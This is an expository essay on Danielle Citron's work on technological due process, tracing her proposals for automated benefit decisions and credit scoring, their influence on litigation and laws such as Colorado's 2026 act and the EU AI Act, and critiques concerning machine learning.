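# The influence and criticism of Danielle Citron's work on algorithmic accountability

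## What did Citron propose for automated decisions and scores?

Danielle Keats Citron is an American law professor at the University of Virginia who teaches and writes about privacy, free expression and civil rights. She became a MacArthur Fellow in 2019 for her work on cyberstalking and intimate privacy, according to her University of Virginia School of Law faculty profile, *Danielle Citron*.

Most of Citron's work on automated decisions appears in two law review articles. The first, from 2008, deals with government software that decides who gets benefits or who may board a plane. The second, written with Frank Pasquale in 2014, deals with companies that rate people for credit, work, housing and insurance.

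Both articles start from procedural due process, the US constitutional duty of government to give notice and a fair hearing before taking away life, liberty or property. Notice means telling people what the government intends to do and why, in enough detail that they can respond at the hearing. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), someone about to lose Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, has a right to a fairly full hearing before the benefits stop. She can present evidence and cross-examine witnesses in front of an impartial official.

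That duty applies to adjudication, which means deciding one person's case on that person's facts, but not to rulemaking, where an agency sets policy for many people at once. Two Supreme Court tax cases illustrate the distinction. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged particular property owners a special tax based on their own circumstances, and the Court held that it owed them a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), the tax applied across the board, and the Court required no hearing because it saw no practical way to give everyone a direct voice. In rulemaking, the agency instead publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and issues a final rule that responds to them and explains its basis.

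### Colorado's benefits system

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that software combines adjudication with rulemaking but keeps the safeguards of neither. Translating written policy into code tends to change the policy, because programmers rarely know welfare law and computer languages have smaller vocabularies than human ones. For instance, food stamp rules limit unemployed childless adults to three months of benefits but allow six exceptions, which refer to further layers of exceptions. A programmer might well code only the three-month limit. The program would then apply a new rule to everybody, although no agency had proposed it and nobody had a chance to comment. It would also decide each individual case, and the people it turned down would have no way to see which rule it had applied.

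Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which handled Medicaid, food stamps and welfare payments. Colorado launched it in September 2004, according to *Electronic Benefits Transfer System*, an audit by the US Agriculture Department's inspector general. The state had piloted it for only twenty days in a few counties. State programmers wrote the tables of eligibility rules, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them.

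*Technological Due Process* reports that programmers encoded over 900 incorrect rules between the launch and April 2007. Citron drew on the state's notes of its corrections, which she got through a public records request. One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that appear in no federal or state law. Another turned away pregnant women. A third violated Colorado law by cutting off food stamps for people with past drug problems. Other mistakes gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify.

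According to the Denver Post, the system made up to 11,000 errors a month. State auditors who sampled case files found at least one error in 72% of food stamp applications and 41% of Medicaid cases, though an error in a file doesn't always mean the household got the wrong amount. Colorado's food stamp error rate for 2005, which presumably counts something narrower, was 7.42%. Colorado looks bad by that measure too, since its rate had been about 2.93% before the launch and the national rate was 5.48%.

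Repairs were slow. The cancer rule stayed in place for about two years despite newspaper coverage. Caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the system's mistakes. In 2011 federal reviewers still found significant delays in Colorado's Medicaid decisions, as the Associated Press reported in *CO Medicaid system plagued by delays* (2011). The reviewers also found that the state had not programmed its system to deny or end benefits for people who didn't qualify.

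Citron illustrates the effect on a claimant with a hypothetical sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps, but the automated system doesn't classify her that way. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, a factual mistake that a hearing could address. Or a programmer may have excluded anyone who stays with relatives, which would be a new policy that should have gone through public comment. The decision may also have depended on whether she was a "beggar", a question that the real system included for caseworkers although no federal or state policy called for it. The woman doesn't know which of these happened, so she can't tell which procedure the state owes her.

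Citron calls Colorado a worst case, but she defends using it as evidence about government software in general because a milder failure would have been harder to notice, and its illegal rules might have stayed hidden. She also points to similar trouble in California and Texas. The Texas evidence is thinner than it sounds, since auditors found wrong food stamp decisions in four of only six test cases, but it does show that Colorado was not the only state with problems.

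In all three states, caseworkers reviewed the computer's recommendations and issued the final decisions, but the errors still went through. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Psychologists have found that people rely on automated advice even when they suspect a malfunction. Some of that research comes from aviation, so applying it to welfare offices is an inference, though what happened in Colorado makes it plausible. Hearings may not fix the problem either, because courts disqualify hearing officers who have a personal stake in a case but not those who trust computers too much.

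### The 2008 remedies

Citron proposed technological due process, a set of safeguards that serve the purposes of notice, hearings and public rulemaking when software makes or shapes a decision. Before applying these safeguards, she would first consider whether to automate the decision at all. She would have people make decisions that call for judgment, such as whether a family's hardship justifies an exception.

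When an agency does automate decisions, Citron wants the system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. The record would include every small step toward the result and name the worker who entered each fact. Colorado's system kept no such record. Some of its notices gave no reason beyond "Eligibility Denied", and one family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. With an audit trail, the agency could tell people the actual reason for a decision. Citron would make audit trails compulsory so that contractors couldn't omit them to save money.

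Citron makes two proposals to counter automation bias in hearings. The first is that agencies train hearing officers about the bias and make clear to them that the software makes mistakes; she cites research in which people with such training scrutinized a computer's suggestions more closely. The second is that officers explain in detail, in writing, why they relied on the computer, identifying each computer-generated fact or legal finding they used. Both measures are cheap, but they depend on the audit trail, because an officer who can't see how the program reached its answer has little to scrutinize.

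Citron's remaining proposals are meant as substitutes for public rulemaking. She argues that vendors should publish their source code, the instructions that programmers write, so that outsiders can compare the coded rules with the official ones. The federal government could make this a condition of technology funding. She allows an exception for systems like the "No Fly" list, where public safety might outweigh openness.

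Citron also proposed that agencies run test suites, collections of made-up cases with known correct answers. Independent policy experts would write the cases, including some unusual ones. The agency would run them before launch, during the rollout and whenever policy changed, and procurement contracts could bar a state from accepting software that failed. This may be the article's most practical idea, since a single test case about a woman with breast cancer could have exposed Colorado's illegal income limit before anyone lost Medicaid. But tests only catch problems the testers think of, and Citron calls testing an imperfect substitute for public participation.

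To encourage participation, she suggests review boards on which the public and affected groups could comment on a system's design and testing. Denver already had a Welfare Reform Board that included welfare recipients. Last, she tentatively suggests that agencies "might consider refraining" from automating policy adopted without rulemaking, such as an informal statement of how an agency reads a regulation. Agencies issue a great deal of policy in that form, so the proposal would have a broad effect if they followed it.

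### Who pays for the expert?

Publishing the code does little for a claimant who can't read it. An analyst in Denver told Citron that deciphering the Colorado system would be slow and expensive even if the code were public. A claimant would need an expert witness, and the Mathews test determines whether the government has to take that cost into account.

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure someone is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, how much extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. Citron expects a request for a software expert to fail this test because the expert would cost far more than one person's benefits are worth.

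She thinks this way of counting suits older procedures, whose cost recurred with every case. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), nine students challenged their suspensions from school. The school could have afforded full hearings for nine students, but it would then have owed one to every student it suspended afterwards, and the Court refused to require that. With software, once an expert has found a bad rule and a programmer has fixed it, every later case gets the right rule at almost no extra cost. A court that looks at one claimant therefore counts the whole cost of the expert but only a small part of the benefit.

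Citron gives no figures, but suppose for illustration that an expert costs $200,000 and has a 50% chance of finding an error that costs each victim $4,000.

- For one claimant, the expected benefit is 0.5 × $4,000 = $2,000. That is a hundredth of the cost, and a court would say no.
- If 1,000 people share the error, the expected benefit is 0.5 × $4,000 × 1,000 = $2 million, ten times the cost.

The break-even point is 100 people. Citron's revised Mathews test would count all of them, with a discount for benefits that arrive years later.

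The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it depends on a judge estimating how many people share an error before anyone has found it. The benefit also depends on the agency then repairing the code, which Colorado took about two years to do for its cancer patients. Citron says only that the revised test "might" support the extra procedure.

### From government decisions to private scores

Citron and Pasquale (2014) concede in *The Scored Society* that none of this binds private companies. The Constitution's due process guarantees restrain the government, and under current law neither the credit bureaus nor FICO, the firm behind the best-known US credit score, counts as part of it. They argue that the values behind due process should apply anyway, because scores now govern access to loans, jobs and homes. A score can also bring about what it predicts, because a borrower with a bad rating pays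 more interest and the higher payments make default more likely.

A scoring system, as Citron and Pasquale use the term, is software that turns data about a person into a rating for decisions of this kind. Their case study is credit. In a study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three big bureaus (FICO scores run from 300 to 850). Citron and Pasquale take the gap as a sign that the scores are arbitrary, unless the bureaus have different, undisclosed aims. Differences in the data each bureau holds could also explain some of it. Consumers can't find out what causes the gap. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets them inspect and correct their credit history, but it doesn't make a bureau reveal how it turns that history into a score.

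The two authors divide scoring into four stages and attach a safeguard to each:

1. Gathering data. Any firm with data on more than 2,000 people should let them inspect it, correct it and learn where it came from, whatever the firm uses it for.
2. Calculating the score. The method should ideally be public. Where a trade secret deserves protection, a closed review by outsiders would take the place of publication.
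3. Disseminating the score. The firm should notify people when it passes their score or data to someone else.
4. Using the score. Systems that affect employment, insurance or health care should need a license and undergo audits, meaning tests of the whole system by outsiders. Licensors could also keep some facts out of scoring altogether, such as a person's presence on a data broker's list of rape victims.

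Regulating the third stage, the sharing of scores, raises First Amendment problems. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of records of doctors' prescriptions for drug marketing. If selling data can count as protected speech, a limit on sharing scores may restrict speech too, and Citron and Pasquale admit that courts might view such a limit unfavorably. They therefore ask for notice to the person scored, and argue that notice only adds speech. They also follow the privacy scholar Neil Richards in reading *Sorrell* narrowly, rather than as a ruling that all data is speech. This is a decent defense of notice, but it would not save a law that stopped a firm from sharing a score. A duty to notify is also still compelled speech, which they acknowledge can raise First Amendment problems of its own.

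Many of these ideas need new legislation, which Citron and her coauthor did not expect Congress to pass. They therefore turned to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can already act against "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. The FTC had used this power in 2008 against a credit card company that cut people's credit using an undisclosed scoring model that penalized them for paying for things like personal counseling with their cards.

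Citron and Pasquale proposed giving the FTC access to scoring systems' data, source code and programmers' notes. Its technologists would audit most systems twice a year, and more often if a company had behaved badly. They would run invented cases through each system, as in the 2008 test suites, and look for patterns tied to race, gender, nationality or sexual orientation. The agency would then issue an impact assessment covering harm to protected groups, arbitrary results, mischaracterizations and losses of privacy, and could recommend ways to reduce them.

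Individuals would get audit trails here too, showing the correlations and inferences behind their scores. If the company insisted on confidentiality, a neutral expert could examine the trail for them.

Citron and Pasquale propose "interactive modeling", which would let people see how a change in their record would affect their score. They imagine a woman with a bill thirty days overdue who can either take out a high-interest payday loan and pay now, or work overtime and pay in forty days. The loan might make sense if leaving a bill unpaid for sixty days would lower her score by 100 points, but she should probably wait if it would lower it by only five. Canada's immigration service already offered something similar, an online test that let would-be residents try out different scenarios. Credit bureaus might object that their formulas change too often for forecasts. Citron and Pasquale reply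 that a bureau could use old versions of its software to show how the same choice would have affected a score on three past dates.

All of this assumes that people know a score exists. Outside credit, companies had no legal duty to tell them, and the authors accept that people can't challenge a score they don't know about. They argue that the FTC could treat some secret scores as unfair and force companies to disclose them, but admit that the agency would have trouble finding these scores.

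## How much did her proposals shape laws on audits, appeals and explanations?

Several laws now resemble what Citron proposed, but resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Notice, reasons and appeals are old legal ideas, and a legislator worried about software could arrive at them without reading legal scholarship. A claim of influence needs more evidence, such as a court, official report, bill or later proposal that cites her, or an author she advised. Even a citation can be weak evidence, since people also cite articles for a single fact.

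By that test, her influence is clearest among legal scholars and in one lawsuit in Arkansas. It is much harder to find in statutes.

### Scholars who took up the model

In *Big Data and Due Process* (2013), Crawford and Schultz titled one section "Technological Due Process: the Citron Analysis" and built their proposal on Citron's analysis. They also thanked her for her feedback.

Crawford and Schultz were worried about companies that guess private facts instead of collecting them. The retailer Target, for instance, used women's purchases to predict which of them were pregnant, then sent them advertising. No customer had told Target she was pregnant, so the usual duties to give notice and get consent when collecting data didn't apply. They called this a predictive privacy harm and pointed out that a guess can hurt someone whether it is right or wrong.

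Crawford and Schultz's remedy is a private-sector version of due process, with notice, a hearing and an impartial adjudicator. For example, a company that used people's search queries to predict which job applicants would do well would have to tell every applicant. An applicant could then examine the data and the logic behind the prediction, and correct the record if necessary. If the company had trade secrets to protect, a "neutral data arbiter" would examine the data and logic instead, and they suggest the FTC for this role. The arbiter would work from an audit trail, as in Citron's 2008 article.

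They accept that hearings won't help everyone. A person who never sees an apartment advertisement, because software rated her a poor prospect, has no decision to appeal. They prefer oversight and audits by public agencies for cases like hers.

Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz drew on sources other than Citron in *Big Data and Due Process*. They took much of their account of a fair hearing from a 1975 article by Judge Henry Friendly, who listed eleven possible elements, and they credit a 2005 article by Daniel Steinbock on due process and government data matching. Citron's 2008 article clearly shaped their proposal, but she can't take sole credit for extending due process from government decisions to private ones, because they applied it to private companies in October 2013, some months before *The Scored Society* came out.

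Other scholars borrowed narrower points. *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), which Citron wrote with the law professor Ryan Calo, reports that Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger cited her in a 2019 article for the argument that agencies make policy when they buy software, and so avoid public comment.

Official and international reports offer less evidence of her influence. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, from an international program on access to financial services, cites *Technological Due Process* in a footnote, but the citation does not show that the report took any recommendation from the article.

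### The Arkansas home-care case

The best evidence that Citron affected a legal outcome comes from Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses there interviewed disabled Medicaid recipients and decided how many hours of home care each should get, up to 56 a week. The state then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into 23 categories. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, describes Bradley Ledgerwood, a man with cerebral palsy whose hours fell from 56 to 32 although his condition hadn't changed.

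Some of the results were absurd. The software recorded an amputee as having no foot problems, so it gave him less help. It gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as someone with quadriplegia alone.

Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued the state in federal court in 2016 on behalf of residents whose care had fallen by an average of 43%. He argued that the state had violated due process because people had no way to learn how it sorted them. De Liban told Calo and Citron that he relied on the arguments in *Technological Due Process* when he drafted his complaint. Citron had an interest in reporting this, and the article doesn't specify which arguments he used, but it identifies the lawyer and the complaint. That is far better evidence of her influence than a similarity between two texts.

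The trial also supported her point about expert witnesses. De Liban asked the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, to work through one plaintiff's case by hand, and Fries found a mistake that nobody at the agency had noticed. De Liban's side said getting this far had taken hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars.

The federal judge barred the state from automating home-care decisions until it could explain the reasons for them. When the agency went on using the algorithm, De Liban sued again, this time in state court. The judge ordered the agency to stop because it had broken Arkansas's rulemaking procedures by asking for public comment without explaining that software would replace human decision-makers. The agency then issued an "emergency" rule to get around the order. The court blocked that too and granted a motion for contempt.

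The state ruling is closer than the federal one to Citron's 2008 argument that software can change policy without public comment, but the judge applied a state statute that already required proper rulemaking. Her article may well have helped De Liban in both cases, but his remark concerned the federal complaint, so there is evidence only for that case.

### Idaho, Houston and Michigan

Idaho built its own software to set budgets for disabled people's home care, and cut many of the budgets sharply. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked why, the state replied that the formula was a trade secret. The lawsuit that followed became a class action for more than 4,000 people.

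In 2016 a federal court ruled that the tool violated due process. More than 18% of the records behind it contained incomplete or unbelievable information, and the state had adopted it knowing that up to 15% of recipients wouldn't get enough money. Brown and colleagues note that the state knew the tool needed to be recalibrated regularly but hadn't recalibrated it. The court found a separate violation in the notices, which gave recipients no explanation they could dispute. It urged the two sides to agree on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, and called for a robust appeals process.

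The Houston case involved jobs rather than benefits. From 2011, a school district rated teachers with software from SAS, a private vendor. The software compared their students' test-score growth with the state average. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers couldn't reproduce their scores to check them, one wrong score could change everyone else's, and the district had never audited the system.

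In the 2017 decision, the judge refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural claim before trial, though Calo and Citron describe him as finding a due process violation. The district later settled and agreed not to fire teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify. Citron wanted vendors to publish their source code, but the judge wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes job decisions with secret algorithms, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

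Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse at least 34,000 people of fraud in two years. The software averaged a person's earnings over a quarter, then treated a week with no reported income as evidence of lying. A due process lawsuit over the accusations ended in a settlement rather than a ruling. The agency agreed to stop collecting money based on the software's fraud findings and to review all of them. It reversed 64% of the cases it reviewed.

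Calo and Citron quote the Idaho and Houston opinions at length but don't mention either opinion citing her. She would have had good reason to mention a citation, so the omission is some evidence against direct influence on those judges. Both courts could also draw on decades of due process precedent.

Her effect on agencies looks even smaller. Calo and Citron write that governments "doubled down on automation" in the decade after her 2008 article, despite the warnings. New York was still using the algorithm from the Arkansas case.

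### Audits

Citron wanted agencies to test their software on made-up cases, and she and Pasquale wanted the FTC to audit private scoring systems. Among later proposals, Crawford and Schultz's again has the strongest link to her work. They cite her 2008 article when they discuss testing software for bias and keeping records that an auditor could use.

Waldman's *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (2019) also calls for independent audits of code and cites both of Citron's articles, but it uses them for examples, such as Colorado's wrong benefit decisions. Waldman is skeptical of procedural remedies in general because he expects companies to use them to serve their own interests. His essay is better evidence that critics of automation read Citron than that they adopted her solutions.

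The testing idea in Citron's 2008 proposals also had an older source, guidance from the Australian government. On private scoring, Edith Ramirez, then chair of the FTC, warned in a 2013 speech that companies might judge people by what data predicted about them rather than by what they had done. Citron and Pasquale were therefore making their case to an agency whose head already shared some of their concerns.

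New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is probably the best-known American audit requirement. Employers may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, tell candidates who live in the city about it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

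Citron and Pasquale had also asked for tests of this kind, but they wanted a regulator with access to the code to run them. In New York the employer arranges the audit, and the law gives the city no comparable access. The audit also covers bias rather than the wider range of errors that concerned Citron in Colorado. None of this establishes a connection between her work and the law.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems to test and document them and build in automatic logs, though many providers may assess their own compliance. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among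 the uses that the delay covers. Citron and Pasquale wrote about much the same fields, where the main duties still don't apply as of December 2026.

### Appeals

Contestability means that a person can, in practice, challenge an automated decision and have it corrected. Citron's 2008 proposal relied on hearings, with officers trained to doubt the computer. De Liban's federal complaint is the strongest link between her proposals and the law on this point, because he used her arguments to challenge real decisions.

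Colorado, the source of her main example, passed an AI law in 2024 that never took effect. In 2026, legislators repealed it and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May. The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. Anyone who gets an adverse decision can ask how to correct wrong personal data and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". They can demand correction of the facts behind a score or prediction, but not of the score or prediction itself.

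The definition of human review is the part that sounds most like Citron. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output. He must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output", a requirement aimed at automation bias.

Even so, the act's known history suggests a different source. Colorado House Democrats said the bill would enact many recommendations of a task force convened by the governor. Unless the task force consulted Citron or used her work, the act's similarity to her proposals only suggests that she influenced it. The act may also do little about the benefits system she studied. It covers public benefits, but it regulates "a person doing business in Colorado", which describes a contractor better than a state agency.

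The act creates no new right to sue, so people who lose out will depend on the attorney general to enforce it. Before 2030, he must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible. His detailed rules were still in draft in October. That month, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a grace period of at least twelve months in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general's office had kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

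California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business must generally let people either opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a human who can overturn it. The exceptions include one for some hiring and admissions tools.

The California rules cover fewer systems than Colorado's. They apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only when software substantially replaces human judgment. A company falls outside them if someone who understands the output analyzes it along with other relevant information and has the power to change the result. Because reviewers tend to defer to software (automation bias), the rules' effect depends a good deal on how strictly California enforces the requirement to "analyze" the output.

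Europe already had rules on automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

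Article 22 of the GDPR resembles technological due process for private companies, but similar European rules predate Citron's work. France restricted automated decisions in 1978, and Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive contained a similar right thirteen years before "Technological Due Process" was published.

### Explanations

An explanation right legally entitles people to be told why an automated system reached a decision about them. Citron's proposal in this area was the audit trail. Crawford and Schultz again provide the clearest link. They discuss her audit trail as a basis for notice, then ask companies to give people access to one.

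Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

It is less clear whether she can use this right yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says that the act's general start date of 2 August 2026 stands and that the Omnibus postpones only certain duties and categories of system. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing the postponed duties, so it has probably applied since August. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is inside that chapter, so a company could argue that the right doesn't apply until December 2027.

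Colorado's act is more specific about timing. A company must tell people beforehand that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe in plain language the decision and the part the software played. It must also explain how to request more information, including the software's name and version and the types and sources of personal data it used. The company can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person so.

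The act's requirements fall short of an audit trail. Companies must keep records for three years, but only those "reasonably necessary" to show that they complied. The act's examples are version numbers, change logs and notes on fixes, rather than every fact and rule behind each decision. Someone could learn that software scored her application and which kinds of data it used, but still not know which fact led to her rejection.

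US credit law is a more likely model for the duty to explain. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give applicants specific reasons for turning them down. Citron and Pasquale themselves treated credit as the one field of scoring that was already regulated. Colorado's act names the credit statutes and lets a lender add the required information to its federal notice instead of sending a second one. It makes a similar allowance for schools covered by the federal student-records law, which dates from the same decade as the credit statutes.

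## Can due-process remedies work for machine learning?

Citron's 2008 remedies assume that a person wrote the rules. Programmers in Colorado typed in the income limit that kept women with cancer off Medicaid, so an audit trail could have shown it. In machine learning, by contrast, a developer gives the software many past cases with known outcomes, and the software sets numerical weights that predict those outcomes. The finished model may contain no rule that anyone could read out at a hearing.

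Suppose a program with rules written by people denies a benefit to anyone who earns over $1,800 a month, and a woman whose income is recorded as $1,900 applies. The program's audit trail would show the limit, her recorded income and the worker who entered it. She could then argue that she earns less than the recorded amount, or that the law contains no such limit.

Now suppose the agency uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of being ineligible, and denies anyone at, say, 60% or above.

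- The model's score is −4, plus monthly income in thousands of dollars, plus 0.8 for each move in the past year, plus 1.2 for returning a form late.
- The woman has moved twice and returned one form late, so her score is −4 + 1.9 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 0.7.
- A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts 0.7 into a 67% chance, and the agency denies her.

She would have been at about 48% with one fewer move, 38% with the form on time, and 55% with an income of $1,400. Any one of these changes would have got her the benefit, so it's hard to say which fact was the reason, and no law makes people ineligible for moving house. The agency could log the whole calculation, and with three inputs the log would be readable. But a real model may combine hundreds of inputs whose effects depend on one another, and she could learn almost nothing from even a complete log.

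The basic doubt about audit trails is that recording how a learned model produced a number doesn't amount to notice. Notice has to give people a reason they can dispute, and there may be no such reason behind the number. The "interactive modeling" that Citron and Pasquale proposed in 2014 partly answers this doubt. It would show the woman which changes would have reversed the result, but not why moving should count against her.

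People still make some of the rules here. Somebody chose the past cases, decided what the model should predict and set the cutoff at 60%. Those are policy choices, and Citron's argument for public comment applies to them about as well as it did to Colorado's income limit.

An agency is more likely to use a learned model to detect fraud than to apply a fixed income limit. In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) describes fraud-detection systems in public benefits as "black boxes" and reports that agencies around the world have used such systems to wrongly accuse thousands of people.

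Frank Pasquale, Citron's coauthor in 2014, opposes another option for agencies, which is to have a chatbot write the missing reasons. He and Malgieri argue in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Experiments in Benefits Administration* that due process requires someone to identify the grounds for a decision in terms people can understand, and that a system that predicts the next word can't do that reliably. A chatbot could write the woman a plausible letter about her income even if the late form had caused the decision.

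Audit trails also leave out options that the software never offered, and this happens with hand-written software too. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* points out that mandatory software can keep officials from using a line of analysis that the law allows. Because the record doesn't mention that analysis, neither the claimant nor a court has any reason to ask about it.

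### Gaming, trade secrets and published code

Companies and agencies often object to disclosure on the grounds that people will game a system once they know how it works. Models rely on signs of what they predict, and people can sometimes change those signs without changing what the model is trying to predict. The woman in the example could have returned her form on time without becoming more eligible. If enough applicants did the same, late forms would stop predicting anything, and disclosure would have made the model worse.

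Some of this "gaming" is harmless or even good. A borrower who starts paying bills on time to raise her credit score has also become a better borrower. Closed review, which Citron and Pasquale proposed in response to trade secrecy, works fairly well against harmful gaming, since neither competitors nor applicants would see the weights.

Interactive modeling is harder to reconcile with secrecy. The invented model above has four unknown numbers, so anyone who could get exact percentages from it could recover the whole formula with four well-chosen queries. Larger models require more queries, but a competitor could automate them. Using old versions of the software, as Citron and Pasquale suggest, would limit what a competitor could learn, and so would rounding the answers.

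In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

Publishing source code isn't enough, because code can be very hard to analyze. A learned model's code mostly describes how the software trains, while the weights come from the data. Outsiders also can't be sure that an agency ran the version it published. They can't test every case either, since 30 yes-or-no facts about an applicant make more than a billion combinations.

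It isn't necessary because cryptography can prove some things about a program that stays secret:

1. Before deciding any cases, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a seal on its program. The seal hides the program, but the agency can't later substitute a different one without being caught.
2. The agency runs the program on the woman's data and tells her the result.
3. It also gives her a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that the sealed program produced this result from her data. She or a court can check the proof without seeing the program.

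Cryptographic proof would protect trade secrets, prevent gaming and stop officials from quietly changing the rules for one person. But it mainly proves that rules were applied consistently, which Kroll and colleagues call "procedural regularity". Colorado could have proved that it applied its illegal income limit to every cancer patient in the same way. Kroll and colleagues also explored technical ways to enforce nondiscrimination, as Calo and Citron note, but someone has to decide what the software should enforce before anyone can prove that it does. Publication therefore still makes sense for hand-written rules, because a welfare lawyer could spot an invented income limit by reading them. For learned models, cryptographic proof plus outside testing looks more useful than published code.

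### Discrimination

Fair procedure doesn't guarantee a fair score. A lender could notify an applicant, correct her data and hear her appeal, and then give her the same low score because its model counts her neighborhood against her. If the neighborhood is a proxy for race, those steps don't correct the racial bias in the score.

Tal Zarsky took up this part of Citron and Pasquale's argument in *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* (2014), examining what "discrimination" means when software does the scoring. Different kinds of discrimination need different remedies. A company may use race on purpose and hide it behind other data. A model may learn from records that prejudiced people created. Or its predictions may be accurate and still exclude more people from one group, because the groups differ in income or debt. An auditor could correct bad records, but in the last case she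 would have to decide whether accuracy excuses the result.

Citron and Pasquale replied the same year in *Promoting Innovation While Preventing Discrimination*, clarifying their antidiscrimination argument and saying it was only one of several grounds for criticizing scoring. They also accepted that existing legal doctrines might be unable to handle the problem and that legislators might have to reform them. That is a fair defense of the 2014 article as a whole, but that concession leaves auditors without a legal standard. Under the audits Citron and Pasquale proposed, the Federal Trade Commission would find gaps between groups and then have to decide which to condemn.

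### A human decision or a better machine?

Many people's first reaction to all this is to demand a human decision-maker. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues against making that a general right. He considers four possible justifications:

- humans might be more accurate across the whole population;
- people have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons;
- machines might fail to give reasons or treat people as individuals;
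- machine decisions might harm society more widely, for instance by shifting power.

Huq finds that none of them supports a general right. He also thinks the line between human and machine decisions is blurry, because people help build every system, and the real dispute is about when they get involved.

One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The city dropped the tool under community pressure in 2018, and people chose where to look instead and found far fewer bad pipes.

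Human decisions about benefits can be poor too. Federal rules call for civil servants to make decisions about food assistance denials, but *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that state agencies handled nearly half of those denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice.

Huq would instead give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 67% of the applicants it rates 67% likely to be ineligible should turn out to be ineligible. Calibration alone is a weak test, because if 30% of all applicants are ineligible, a model that assigns 30% to everybody is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish eligible applicants from ineligible ones. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality.

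Even with a good model, the agency could wrongly deny the woman in the example. If it denies everyone rated at 67% and the model is calibrated, about a third of those people are eligible. Each of them has a strong claim to the benefit, and the model's accuracy across the population doesn't help them. They need a hearing to show that they are exceptions. Huq makes a good case against always requiring a human to make the original decision, but his case against letting a human correct it afterwards is much weaker.

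Huq and Citron also disagree less than the title of his article suggests. He would keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical judgment, and out of fields where no measure tracks what the agency cares about. For example, employers shouldn't use software to evaluate workers if no good measure of job performance exists. Citron's 2008 article likewise left decisions that call for judgment to people.

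### What the court records show

The largest body of evidence on how benefits software fails comes from lawsuits. Gules-Guctas (2025), in *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, analyzed 71 federal and state court dockets challenging algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment and food benefits. She traced the systems' departures from the law to errors in how agencies translated legal requirements into computer logic. Flawed data, bad design choices and the limits of the systems themselves caused these errors.

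This is much the same failure that Citron described in Colorado, which suggests that her remedies for badly coded rules aren't obsolete. But Gules-Guctas doesn't think they are enough. She calls the errors a systemic governance problem and asks for coordinated legal, organizational and technical oversight instead of repairs after the fact.

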